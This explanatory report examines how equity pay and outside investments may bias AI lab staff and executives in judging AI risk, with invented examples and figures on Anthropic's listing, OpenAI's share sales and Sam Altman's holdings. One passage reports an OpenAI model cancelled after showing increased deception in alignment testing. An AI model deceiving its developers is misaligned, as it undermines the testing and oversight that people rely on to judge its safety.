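# Equity stakes and compensation as influences on AI developers' risk judgments

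## What is a financial conflict of interest, and how could it change a judgment of risk?

Equity is ownership in a company, or a right to acquire it, and its value rises and falls with the company's. Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable general AI models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among them), pay their staff partly in equity. Many employees hold millions of dollars' worth, and some founders hold billions. The same people judge how dangerous their employers' products are when they estimate the odds of a catastrophe, design the tests, and decide whether a model goes on sale. Critics of the industry, and some people inside it, suspect that the money influences these judgments. People in medicine and finance have dealt with the same suspicion for decades, and most of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from medicine.

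In the standard definition, from Dennis Thompson's *Understanding financial conflicts of interest* (1993), a conflict of interest is a set of conditions in which a secondary interest, such as financial gain, tends to unduly influence professional judgment about a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research. The Institute of Medicine's *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice* (2009) revised this definition so that the circumstances need only create a risk of undue influence. For someone at an AI lab, the primary interest is public safety and the secondary interest is the value of their shares.

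In the report's second chapter, *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, the committee calls most secondary interests legitimate, even desirable, and objects to them only when they outweigh the primary interest in a decision. Secondary interests also include promotion, recognition and favours to friends. Rules concentrate on money because it is easier to measure and regulate, and the committee does not claim that money corrupts more than the others.

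A conflict of interest is therefore a fact about a person's situation, not a finding of bias or a judgment of their character. People often say they would never let money sway them, and that may be true, but the conflict still exists. The National Academies committee saw little use in examining motives case by case, since outsiders can rarely infer them and a serious attempt would be intrusive. It also rejected the argument that people should judge the decision and ignore the finances, because most of those affected by a decision cannot assess it, and those who can may manage it only after the damage. Injuries from a drug can at least be counted afterward, but no one would be left to assess a forecast of human extinction after the event.

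*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, discloses that several of its recommendations could expand the market for the services of Irregular, a firm that tests and audits AI systems. Three of its authors, Gil Gekker, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo, work for Irregular, and Lahav and Nevo co-founded it and own equity in it. The recommendations may be sound, but these three authors stand to gain from them.

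Financial interests can also favour playing a danger up. Max von Thun, director of Open Markets Institute Europe, told Tom's Hardware (*AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*) that he thinks many views about AI safety are "very genuinely held". He also thinks commercial motives play a large part, because cheaper rivals are threatening the big American labs just as those labs call for stricter rules.

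### What a stake could change

A stake could change what a person believes about a risk, what they say about it, what they choose to study or publish, and what they decide. Any one of these can shift while the others stay put. Four invented people at a lab show how:

- An engineer who once put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% comes, after two years of rising share prices, to put it at 3%, and means it.
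- A policy manager still believes 10% and tells a legislative hearing that the risk is remote.
- The head of a red team (staff who attack a model to find its faults) spends the weeks before a launch on offensive language and never tests whether the model will help someone break into a power grid.
- An executive accepts every finding of the red team and releases the model anyway, because a competitor will launch next week.

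An anonymous survey might show that the policy manager's private view differs from the public one. It would show nothing unusual about the engineer, who would give the same answer in private as in public. Neither a survey nor a hearing would reveal the test that nobody ran.

Real lab staff make all these kinds of judgments, and some are simply probabilities. Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI employee and former chief scientist of the British government's AI safety institute, has put the chance of human extinction from smarter-than-human AI at around 50%, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. The newspaper notes that nobody can test such a prediction. If a forecaster's estimate drifts too high or too low, no result will correct it.

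Other judgments concern thresholds, which a lab sets in advance to mark when a model becomes too dangerous to handle in the ordinary way. David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in the autumn of 2026, helped draft its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company judges whether a model is too risky to release. He also oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. People have to choose each threshold and decide which side of it an ambiguous test score falls on. They also have to decide what to tell the public in the published report, or system card, and how prominently.

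On September 28, 2026, OpenAI cancelled the launch of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after internal testing. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had done poorly on tests of alignment (whether it acts as its makers intend) and had shown more deception, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. OpenAI's staff hold equity, yet the company gave up the launch, so a conflict of interest does not by itself determine the decision. OpenAI released a separate model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the following day.

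### How equity pay works

How much money a judgment of risk could cost the person making it depends on the terms of their equity. For example, a hypothetical engineer, Lena, joins a private lab when its shares are worth $100 each. The lab grants her 4,800 restricted stock units and 2,400 stock options. A restricted stock unit is a promise to give her one share if she stays in the job, though some private companies add a second condition, such as a stock-market listing. A stock option is a right to buy one share later at a price fixed now, in her case $100. If the share price is *S*, each unit is worth *S*. Each option is worth *S* − 100, or nothing when *S* is below 100. These sums ignore tax and the extra value an option has because she can wait before using it.

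Lena owns none of the grant on her first day. It vests, meaning it becomes hers, on a schedule that gives her a quarter on her first anniversary and the rest in 36 equal monthly steps. If she resigns in month eleven, she leaves with no equity. Actual schedules vary. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, quit Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about AI. He had been there four months, and employees had to stay six for their stock to vest, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. He gave up that equity but kept his shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, and conceded at a Stanford event that giving those up would make his case easier to argue.

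After two years Lena's shares are worth $300 each, but her lab is private, so she can't sell them on a public market. The lab holds a tender offer, an organised sale in which employees may sell shares to investors or back to the company at a set price. The terms let her sell a fifth of her vested shares, and she sells 480 for $144,000. A year later the lab lists on a stock exchange at $400 a share, but a lockup bars insiders from selling for six months.

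| Month | Share price | Vested equity she still holds | Unvested equity, lost if she leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $0 | $480,000 |
| 12 | $150 | $210,000 | $630,000 |
| 24, after the tender offer | $300 | $816,000 | $960,000 |
| 36, at the listing | $400 | $1,788,000 | $660,000 |
| 48 | $400 | $2,448,000 | $0 |

The amount Lena would forfeit by leaving doubles in two years, even though half the grant has vested, because the share price has tripled. During the lockup, she also cannot sell ahead of bad news. She holds 3,120 shares and 1,800 vested options, so a 10% fall in the price, $40 a share, would cost her $196,800. Options gain and lose value more sharply than shares. A fall from $300 to $150 halves the value of a share but cuts the value of her option by three quarters. Below $100 the option is already worthless, so a further fall doesn't reduce its value.

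### From money to judgment

The US Office of Research Integrity, which oversees the honesty of publicly funded health research, warns that researchers may let such interests take precedence "knowingly or unknowingly". Much of the psychological research concerns people who do so unknowingly. In *How Psychological Research Can Inform Policies for Dealing with Conflicts of Interest*, an appendix to the 2009 report, Jason Dana draws on the psychologist Thomas Gilovich to explain how this happens. When people would like a claim to be true, they ask "Can I believe this?" and look for something that supports it, but when a claim is unwelcome, they ask "Must I believe this?" and look for a reason to reject it. Dana's example is a doctor who earns money by prescribing a treatment and so demands less proof that it works.

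This asymmetry can do a lot of damage even when every step is honest. Suppose a safety test gives the wrong answer one time in five, whether the model is safe or dangerous. Lena accepts a reassuring result at once, but when the result is alarming she suspects a bug, runs the test again and goes by the second result. If the two runs err independently, she passes a dangerous model 20% of the time on the first run and another 16% of the time (0.8 × 0.2) on the second, so her rate of missed dangers rises from 20% to 36%. Her rate of false alarms about safe models falls from 20% to 4%. Checking alarming results is good practice, but checking only those shifts her errors toward missed dangers. Lena would sincerely describe herself as careful, and experiments suggest that neither wanting to be accurate nor being taught about bias reliably cures the habit.

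A stake can also affect which tests people run. The Online Ethics Center's *Topics: Conflicts of Interest* describes scientists who, without noticing, favour approaches likely to yield marketable findings. It adds that bias can also enter later, from the enrolment of trial subjects to the choice of statistical methods. AI labs are usually short of time before a launch. If a team spends that time on the faults that are easy to fix, each figure in the safety report can be accurate while the report as a whole makes the system look safer than it is.

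People can feel loyal to whoever pays them without thinking about share prices. Dana cites a review of the social science literature which found that even small gifts make people feel they owe something in return. By that reasoning, a salary alone might lead an employee to soften a safety report, and selling their shares would not remove the influence. Outside auditors can be influenced in the same way, which is why *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party checks on the labs, favours moving to payment models that keep auditors financially independent of the companies they audit.

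Fear of losing unvested pay mainly affects what people say and decide. At month 24, Lena may be certain that a launch is reckless, but objecting too loudly could cost her the job and $960,000 in unvested pay, so she raises the matter once, politely, and lets it drop. Employees can also fear losing equity that has already vested. For years, OpenAI required departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements to keep theirs, a practice that became public in 2024.

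The remaining case is deliberate misstatement, where a person knows one thing and reports another. Dana describes an orthodox economic account that treats every case of giving in to a conflict as deliberate, the result of weighing costs and benefits, and so recommends closer monitoring and stiffer penalties. Those might well deter a liar, but they do much less about Lena's reruns, because she isn't aware of anything she ought to stop doing. For that reason, the Online Ethics Center says unintentional bias can be the more serious threat.

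### Why insiders might differ anyway

Suppose a survey found that lab employees rate the danger of AI lower than outside researchers do. Bias could explain the gap, but so could a selection effect, in which groups differ because of who joins them rather than how membership changes people. Imagine 1,000 researchers, half of whom put the chance of catastrophe at 2% and half at 20%. A lab offers all of them jobs, and 60% of the less worried half and 20% of the more worried half accept. The lab's 400 recruits give an average estimate of 6.5%, and the 600 who stayed outside give 14%, even though nobody has changed their mind or received a share yet.

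Departures can widen such a gap, since Coxon and Robinson took their worries with them when they left. Selection can also work in the opposite direction, if people join a lab's safety team because the danger frightens them. Vesting also gives worried employees a reason to stay.

Employees may also judge risk differently from outsiders because they have better information. They see unreleased models and unpublished test results, which may justify more or less confidence than an outsider has. For example, anyone who saw the GPT-6.1 Astra results before September 28 had grounds for concern that the public lacked. Separating the effect of knowledge from the effect of money would require a comparison group of people who know as much as employees but have no financial stake, and such people are scarce. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that many experts on frontier AI hold equity in the companies. It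 recommends that lead auditors hold none in the company they audit, but would let others on the team hold some if they disclose it.

Random assignment of stakes avoids both problems. Laboratory experiments use it, but no AI company assigns shares at random. Dana points out that even good evidence of this kind cannot establish that a particular person's opinion is biased, because researchers detect bias by comparing group averages, ideally against a control group. If Lena says the risk is 3%, her shares are a reason to examine her argument more closely, but they don't show that the number is wrong.

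## How much company equity do frontier lab staff and leaders hold?

Lena, the invented engineer, held about $2.4 million in equity after four years, which is small by the standards of some frontier labs. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. At the listing price, its employees' outstanding awards averaged about $43 million per person, and each of its seven founders held stock worth close to $20 billion.

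Anthropic's numbers are the most reliable for any lab, because a company must file a prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public, and investors can sue over false statements in it. The main figures for OpenAI come from testimony and press reports. Firms that trade or study private shares also publish estimates of how many employees have become rich, but they have to guess who received what.

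### Anthropic's founders and directors

Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reproduces the founders' share counts from the prospectus. The counts appear below, with values calculated at the listing price of $83.

| Founder | Role | Shares after the listing | Value at $83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive | 237,259,602 | $19.7 billion |
| Daniela Amodei | President and board chair | 238,030,562 | $19.8 billion |
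| Tom Brown | Chief compute officer | 240,794,662 | $20.0 billion |
| Jack Clark | Head of the Anthropic Institute | 238,893,462 | $19.8 billion |
| Jared Kaplan | Chief science officer | 238,972,792 | $19.8 billion |
| Sam McCandlish | Chief architect | 240,005,472 | $19.9 billion |
| Christopher Olah | Head of interpretability research | 239,504,042 | $19.9 billion |

Olah's stake, which is as large as the chief executive's, matters most for judgments of risk because he leads Anthropic's interpretability research. This research tries to work out what is happening inside a model, and labs hope to use it to catch dangerous behaviour that ordinary tests miss.

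Options and stock units make up only about 1% of each listed holding. The founders already own the rest, so they would keep it if they resigned, whereas Lena had to stay to collect. Each founder's stake loses roughly $240 million in value for every dollar the share price falls. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day and, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), at $88.30 on the second, which cut each founder's stake by about $2.1 billion.

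Each of them sold 3,378,378 shares in the offering, for about $280 million before fees and tax, which was 1.4% of what they had. They could sell far more in time without giving up control. A company that the seven founders own together holds a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* explains that a founder can sell or give away 98% of their listing-date stock before losing their say over that share. (All seven have made non-binding pledges to give away 80%.)

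A filing lists 9.5 million shares, nearly all of them in options, for Krishna Rao, the finance chief, who joined in April 2024. If all the options have the $1.30 exercise price of his 2024 grant, the holding was worth about $775 million at the listing price.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes its Long-Term Benefit Trust as a body of "financially disinterested trustees" with the power to elect a majority of the board. The directors hold stock, though far less than the founders. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, and Christopher Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft, each have stock units worth about $780,000 at $83 a share. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, has shares and units worth $14.6 million. Liddell and his wife also expressed interest in buying up to $3 million of shares in the offering, and a charitable fund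 that Hastings set up expressed interest in up to $300 million.

### The average Anthropic employee

For everyone below the top, Anthropic filed only totals. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* gives them as of September 30, 2026: options on 1.77 billion shares at an average exercise price of $2.91, and restricted stock units covering another 1.03 billion. The company had about 5,300 employees on that date. At $83 a share, an average option yields a gain of $80.09, so the sum runs as follows:

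- Options: 1.77 billion × $80.09 = $141.8 billion
- Stock units: 1.03 billion × $83 = $85.5 billion
- Total: $227.2 billion
- Per employee: $227.2 billion ÷ 5,300 = $42.9 million

Other estimates differ slightly. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*, rounds the options to 1.8 billion and puts other awards at over 1.1 billion, which would raise the mean to about $44 million. NDTV Profit's figure is $43.9 million, but it does not deduct what employees must pay to exercise their options. The share price makes a bigger difference. The same calculation gives $50.4 million at the first day's close and $45.7 million at the second's.

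The mean is a poor guide to what a typical employee has. Former employees can hold vested options too, so some of the $227 billion belongs to people who are not among the 5,300. The total also leaves out the ordinary shares held by anyone who exercised their options before September 30. These two errors shift the mean in opposite directions, and nobody outside the company can say how far they cancel. The total is before tax, and a high earner in San Francisco, where Anthropic is based, can owe around half the value of a stock unit in income tax.

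Much of the equity has not vested. *Anthropic's record $81-bn IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*, a Reuters report carried by VCCircle, gives figures from the filing. Option holders had paper gains of $119 billion on September 30, and about $73 billion of that had vested, leaving 39% unvested. According to NDTV Profit's account of the filing, the 1.03 billion stock units would not have met their service condition by the day of the listing. If 39% of the option gains were also unvested at $83 a share, about $140 billion of the $227 billion was unvested, including the stock units, or some $26 million per employee.

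The $26 million may be the more useful average for judging a conflict of interest. Leavers normally forfeit unvested awards, so little of that money should belong to former staff, and it approximates what the average employee would have lost by resigning on the day of the listing. Andrew Benson, chief executive of the private-share marketplace Hill, told CNN that Anthropic had seen very little attrition and that staff understood what they could give up by leaving. Low attrition is consistent with staff having that much to lose, though people also stay at companies because they like the work or believe in it.

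### Why colleagues hold such different amounts

Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 in September 2026, so more than four in five had joined within the previous 21 months. Over much the same period its share price rose about fifteenfold. Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* lists what investors paid at each funding round, adjusted for a later ten-for-one split. Suppose an employee had received $1 million of stock at each of those prices:

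| Funding round | Price per share | Value of that stock at $83 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $5.61 | $14.8 million |
| September 2025 | $14.10 | $5.9 million |
| February 2026 | $25.91 | $3.2 million |
| May 2026 | $58.90 | $1.4 million |

Two engineers with the same job and the same nominal grant could therefore differ tenfold in wealth because one joined 14 months earlier. Staff who joined before either of them did better still. Anthropic's options outstanding at the end of 2023 had an average exercise price of 52 cents, according to VCCircle. Around 12,100 such options were worth $1 million at the listing price.

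The value of an employee's equity depends much more on when they joined than on their seniority or responsibility. VCCircle found a May 2024 advertisement for an administrative job managing calendars, arranging conferences and handling expense claims. It offered a salary of $140,000 to $190,000 and described equity as a major part of the pay. Someone who took that job may now be richer than a senior safety researcher hired in 2026. An employee's stake therefore doesn't show how much influence they have over the company's decisions, and studies of how money affects judgment would need data on both.

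Hill estimated that about 5,100 employees, or 96% of the workforce, held more than $1 million at the listing, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*. Hill put up to 2,800 above $10 million and about 600 above $100 million. If the 2,800 are all current staff, they make up 53% of the workforce, which would put the median stake a little over $10 million, or about a quarter of the mean.

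That inference is fragile, because Hill had published much lower numbers weeks earlier, when people expected a valuation of more than $1.5 trillion. Another article of the same name, Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, quotes them from The Observer: about 50 employees above $100 million, 1,200 above $10 million and another 3,000 above $1 million. By those numbers, fewer than a quarter of staff passed $10 million, and the median was between $1 million and $10 million. The later estimate has twelve times as many people above $100 million, and the share price does not explain the difference.

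Sacra, a research firm, estimated that roughly 2,800 current and former employees could hold at least $1 million in vested equity before tax, at a valuation of $1.35 trillion. This estimate and Hill's 5,100 can both be true because they count different things, and most recent hires have had little time to vest. Both firms told Reuters that their estimates came from models and public information, and Reuters could not verify either. The prospectus has no breakdown by employee that could be used to check them.

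### When employees can sell

Anthropic's staff had two reported chances to sell shares before the listing. In 2025 the company offered to buy back up to 20% of the shares of anyone who had worked there for at least two years, capped at $2 million each, valuing the company at $61.5 billion. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* put the buyback's total at several hundred million dollars. In the second sale, a tender offer completed in April 2026, selected holders sold 179.9 million shares at $25.91 each, for about $4.66 billion, according to filed figures in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Protos names Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and her husband, Holden Karnofsky, among the sellers.

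Seven months later those shares would have been worth $14.9 billion at the listing price. Employees who had sold to reduce their risk gave up more than two thirds of that value. Their colleagues could see this, which gave even staff who might sensibly have diversified a strong reason to keep their savings in one company.

The listing loosened the limits but did not remove them. Non-founder employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first trading day and can sell another 35% after the company publishes its 2026 annual results. An employee with $10 million in vested stock could therefore sell $1 million at once but would have to wait until 2027 to sell the next $3.5 million. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* reports that the founders cannot sell most of their stock for 365 days. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* gives a schedule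 that runs well into 2027, with more stock released after successive quarterly results.

Once those two windows have passed, most employees will have to sell through 10b5-1 plans, which under US securities law fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. Other large technology companies generally reserve these plans for executives. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* says that Anthropic will make many employees wait 60 days between setting up a plan and the first sale. These rules are meant to prevent insider trading and should do so well. They also prevent an engineer who sees an alarming test result from quickly selling shares and then speaking out, even after the lockup ends.

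### OpenAI

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm with capped returns for investors and employees, with any excess going to the nonprofit. Employees received profit participation units, which were claims on a share of the company's future profits. The units paid nothing because OpenAI was losing money, but employees could sell them in tender offers at a price that reflected investors' valuation of the whole business. In practice, staff gained from a rising valuation much as shareholders do.

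OpenAI's capped-profit arrangement ended in October 2025, when the company reorganised as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. Ordinary stock replaced the capped claims, which removed the limit on what employees could earn if the company had extreme commercial success.

The same month, current and former staff sold $6.6 billion of stock to investors. According to press reports, more than 600 people took part and about 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million. Those 75 would account for about $2.25 billion, a third of the total, so the others would have sold an average of no more than $8.3 million each. The reports don't include how much stock the sellers kept, and someone who reached the $30 million limit may have kept many times that amount. In August 2026 OpenAI reportedly bought back about $7 billion more from staff at a valuation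 of $852 billion.

OpenAI also grants new stock each year, worth an average of about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to The Wall Street Journal. That figure isn't directly comparable to Anthropic's $43 million, because it covers one year of grants at the price when OpenAI made them, while Anthropic's covers several years of grants valued at a share price that has multiplied since. A fair comparison would need the current value of everything OpenAI's employees hold.

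Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that his stake was worth nearly $30 billion, which would make it one of the largest direct stakes in the industry. At a valuation of $852 billion, that would be about 3.5% of OpenAI, a slightly larger fraction than each Anthropic founder has of Anthropic's main class of shares. Sam Altman, the chief executive, told a US Senate hearing in 2023 that he held no equity in OpenAI, though he has investments in other companies.

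### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Staff at the other three labs own stock in companies that do much more than build AI models. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, so its researchers receive Alphabet shares, whose price depends heavily on advertising and cloud computing. Delaying one model would probably affect that price less than a similar delay would affect Anthropic's share price. Alphabet shares also give DeepMind's staff an indirect stake in a rival, because Google is a large investor in Anthropic. The amount of stock held by DeepMind's staff alone is not public.

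The evidence on Meta comes from accounts of what it offered a few researchers. In June 2025 Altman said Meta had been offering OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, but he was talking about a competitor that was trying to hire his employees, and Meta's chief technology officer disputed his account. That summer The New York Times reported that Meta had agreed to pay one 24-year-old researcher, Matt Deitke, about $250 million over four years. Packages like this went to people several labs wanted at once, so they indicate little about ordinary pay in Meta's AI teams. They do show what a sought-after researcher could get by moving, which gives those few people less reason to stay for their unvested stock.

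xAI merged with SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, in 2026, and SpaceX listed in June. IBTimes UK relays a CNN comparison that the listing made about 4,400 paper millionaires among SpaceX's 22,000 employees, or one in five, against Hill's 96% at Anthropic. Many of those 4,400 had worked on rockets or satellites for over a decade, and the number does not separate out the people who build xAI's models. It is an estimate for the parent company and says almost nothing about the lab.

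### What is still unknown

No frontier lab has published the median stake of its employees. For Anthropic, the best available inference is a median between about $1 million and a little over $10 million, depending on which of Hill's estimates one uses. There is too little information about the other labs to infer even a range this wide.

The equity stakes of safety staff are even harder to establish. US rules require a prospectus to show the holdings of directors, top executives and shareholders who sell in the offering, and Olah's figure appears among them. The rules do not cover the people who run dangerous-capability tests, write the system cards or set the thresholds, unless they belong to one of those groups. Safety staff at Anthropic may have more equity than their colleagues if many of them joined early, or less if the safety teams grew late. Outsiders also cannot see how much equity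 any of them has sold or what other wealth they have, and a $5 million stake matters differently to someone who already has $50 million.

The labs have most of the information about staff equity, since they must keep records of every grant, vesting date and sale. A lab could publish the median and range of equity held by its safety teams and by the rest of its staff, in broad bands, without identifying anyone. Researchers could then at least check whether employees with larger stakes give lower estimates of risk.

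## What outside investments do AI executives hold?

An executive can profit from an AI company's growth without owning any of it, through an indirect interest, which is a holding in a supplier, customer or partner whose value rises when the AI company grows or signs a deal. Suppose an executive owns 1% of a lab and 30% of a power company, and the lab agrees to pay the power company $100 million more than its electricity is worth. The executive loses $1 million on the lab shares and gains $30 million on the power company. An indirect interest can therefore reward an executive for a deal that is bad for the lab, which someone who held only lab shares would have had reason to oppose.

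Sam Altman is the best-documented case, because Elon Musk's lawsuit made many of his holdings public. He has no direct stake in OpenAI, which paid him a salary of $66,000 in 2024, according to *Sam Altman's side hustles blur the line*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that he confirmed under oath that he holds an indirect stake through Y Combinator, the startup incubator he used to run.

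On the same day in May 2026, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, showed the court a list of Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. CNA's *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* gives their value at the end of 2025. The largest was a $1.7 billion stake in Helion Energy, which is trying to build a fusion power plant. Altman also held $633 million in the payments company Stripe, $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which works on drugs against ageing, and $3.2 million in the chip maker Cerebras. He had already sold his Reddit shares, which were worth more than $600 million when the company listed in 2024.

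The Wall Street Journal reported in June that Sam Altman's portfolio included more than 80 companies. At least ten of them had deals with OpenAI or were discussing one, according to 新智元's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), a hostile Chinese summary of the Journal's findings. Altman has pledged startup shares as collateral for a credit line with JPMorgan, which he uses to make further investments. A fall in the shares' value could therefore cause him trouble even if he had no plans to sell.

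### Helion, Cerebras and Retro

Altman first invested in Helion in 2014, according to the Journal, or 2015, according to his testimony. He added $375 million in 2021, his largest single investment up to then. In late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and vouched for it as a good deal. OpenAI signed a first agreement to secure future energy from the company in 2024. Altman testified that he was "recused from it on both sides" and did not sign it.

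Investors valued Helion, which has no revenue, at $5.4 billion in January 2025, so Altman's $1.7 billion stake was about 31% of the company. By early 2026 Helion was running short of cash, and Altman proposed that OpenAI invest roughly $500 million at a valuation of about $35 billion. Before allowing for the new shares, that deal would have raised the value of his 31% on paper by some $9 billion, to about $11 billion.

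Some employees who assessed the proposal doubted that Helion's technology would work, and OpenAI refused to invest, but it took a right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of Helion's electricity by 2035, roughly the output of 25 Hoover Dams. Helion then cited that contract in talks with investors, according to the Journal's sources. So the contract could raise the value of Altman's stake before Helion delivered any power.

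In June, Helion raised $465 million at a $15.5 billion valuation (Tech Times, *Helion Raises $465 Million at $15.5 Billion*, 2026). Thrive Capital, a large investor in OpenAI, led the round. Inc. Russia (2026) lists SoftBank's Vision Fund and Good Ventures, a foundation that also funds AI safety work, among the other investors. SoftBank first invested in Helion in the previous round, after Altman asked it to, while SoftBank was negotiating a $40 billion investment in OpenAI. Altman's recusal inside OpenAI does not address requests like that one, because OpenAI's backers have their own reasons to keep him happy.

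The Journal's June figures put Sam Altman's Helion stake at $4.1 billion or more after the new round. Forbes estimated his total fortune at $3.5 billion in September, according to Infobae's *Patrimonio neto de Sam Altman en septiembre de 2026* (2026). Both figures can be right only if the Journal and Forbes treated debt or unlisted shares differently. In October the US government announced plans to invest $175 million in Helion, as Stenlund (2026) reported in *USA går in med miljarder i Sam Altmans kärnfusionsbolag*. The investment would give the company a backer that doesn't depend on Altman's goodwill.

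Altman has a small personal stake in Cerebras, which has a huge contract with OpenAI. He had been an investor for almost a decade when OpenAI agreed, in early 2026, to buy up to 750 megawatts of computing power from Cerebras over three years for more than $10 billion. Cerebras went public in May, and his shares rose more than sixfold from their December value, which implies a holding of about $20 million, or roughly half a percent of his wealth. Molo questioned him about the contract, but CNA's account of the testimony describes recusals only for Helion and Reddit.

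Retro's link with OpenAI is scientific. MIT Technology Review reported in 2023 that Altman had supplied the $180 million Retro launched with, and in 2025 that OpenAI had built a model to help Retro redesign proteins. OpenAI said Altman was not directly involved in that work. His stake had grown to $258 million by the end of 2025, but Retro is private, so it is hard to say how much of the increase came from the partnership.

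### Greg Brockman

Brockman's direct stake in OpenAI is worth far more than anything else he owns. He disclosed at the trial that he also holds shares in Helion and Cerebras, according to The American Bazaar. He reportedly owns a stake in CoreWeave, which rents computing power to OpenAI. Forbes values his shares in Stripe, where he was an early employee, at about $471 million.

In 2017 Altman gave Brockman a share, then worth $10 million, of his family office, the private firm that manages Altman's investments. Jared Birchall, who runs Musk's family office, learned of this from Altman and told Musk in an email that lawyers read in court. Birchall warned that Brockman would have "a greater allegiance to Sam as a result". When a lawyer asked Brockman whether he was loyal to Altman, he replied, "I don't know I would say it quite like that."

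Birchall was not a neutral observer, because he worked for Musk, who was then negotiating with Altman and Brockman over control of OpenAI. But the conflict of interest he described doesn't depend on his motives. Brockman gains when Altman's investments do well, and he received a valuable gift from a colleague whose proposals he has to judge.

Brockman now oversees OpenAI's computing infrastructure as well as its products, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI总裁Greg Brockman身家255亿美元首次进入福布斯美国富豪榜前50* (2026). If Altman recuses himself from a decision on chips or power, Brockman would be an obvious person to make it, and he owns shares in some of the same suppliers as Altman. Brockman's OpenAI stake is so much larger than those shares that a contract that was bad for OpenAI would probably cost him more than it earned him, so he has better reason than Altman to negotiate hard.

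### What recusal means at OpenAI

Recusal usually means that a person with a conflict takes no part in a decision, but Altman has used the word for different arrangements at OpenAI. Molo accused him of leading the negotiations for a content deal with Reddit in 2024 while he still held Reddit shares. Altman answered that other people had been in the room and that the board was to approve any final terms. He called this "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal", though by his own account he gave up only the final decision.

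Sam Altman stayed out of OpenAI's decisions about Helion but still proposed that OpenAI invest $500 million in it. The people who then had to assess the idea worked for him. Some avoided a Slack channel set up to discuss it because they worried that their comments might come up in court, so the written record may understate how many employees had doubts. OpenAI's refusal to invest shows that its staff and board could turn him down.

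Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, testified that Altman had been "forthright" and "proactive and transparent" about his other companies, according to Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI’s IPO*. When directors dismissed Altman for five days in November 2023, some felt they could not tell how he might gain from deals he was pursuing for OpenAI. The board that took over created an audit committee to review conflicts of interest and strengthened its policy on them. OpenAI has not published the policy's details or the committee's findings, so outsiders cannot check whether the Reddit arrangement followed the rules.

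Public filings give limited information about executives' outside investments. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, which Altman signed, lists eight of the organisation's nine directors as independent and reports no business with its officers or with entities they control. But the return covers the nonprofit parent, which had one employee that year, rather than the subsidiaries that run the commercial business. Altman's own stake in Helion, about 31%, was also below the form's 35% threshold for control.

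The nonprofit's board gives OpenAI a check that doesn't depend on Altman. It appoints the operating company's directors, and OpenAI's *Our structure* describes every nonprofit board member except Altman as independent. One of them, Zico Kolter, chairs the committee that oversees safety and security in developing and releasing models.

### What the trial and the inquiries established

Musk sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charity he helped fund and enriched themselves. According to Ruwitch (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*, Musk wanted up to $150 billion paid to the nonprofit, both men removed from their posts, and the for-profit company unwound. The jury rejected the suit because Musk had filed it too late, so the verdict doesn't settle whether any of the deals were improper. The evidence is still useful, and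 much of it is sworn, but Musk's lawyers chose many of the documents and Musk owns a competitor.

In May, James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Altman asking for a briefing and OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies by May 22, as well as everything connected with the audit committee, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Oversight chair seeks information from OpenAI's Sam Altman about potential financial conflicts* (2026). Days later, ten Republican state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, to examine OpenAI's filings before it listed. The SEC declined to comment. No finding from either inquiry has become public. Both letters cite the Journal's reporting, so they give its account political weight but don't independently confirm it.

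The attorneys general complained that because Altman has no direct equity in OpenAI, his interests "have only limited alignment" with its financial performance. This concern is about shareholders, and boards of public companies usually address it by barring large outside stakes and paying the chief executive in company stock. Doing the same for Altman would give him less reason to favour Helion and more reason to play down any danger that threatened OpenAI's share price.

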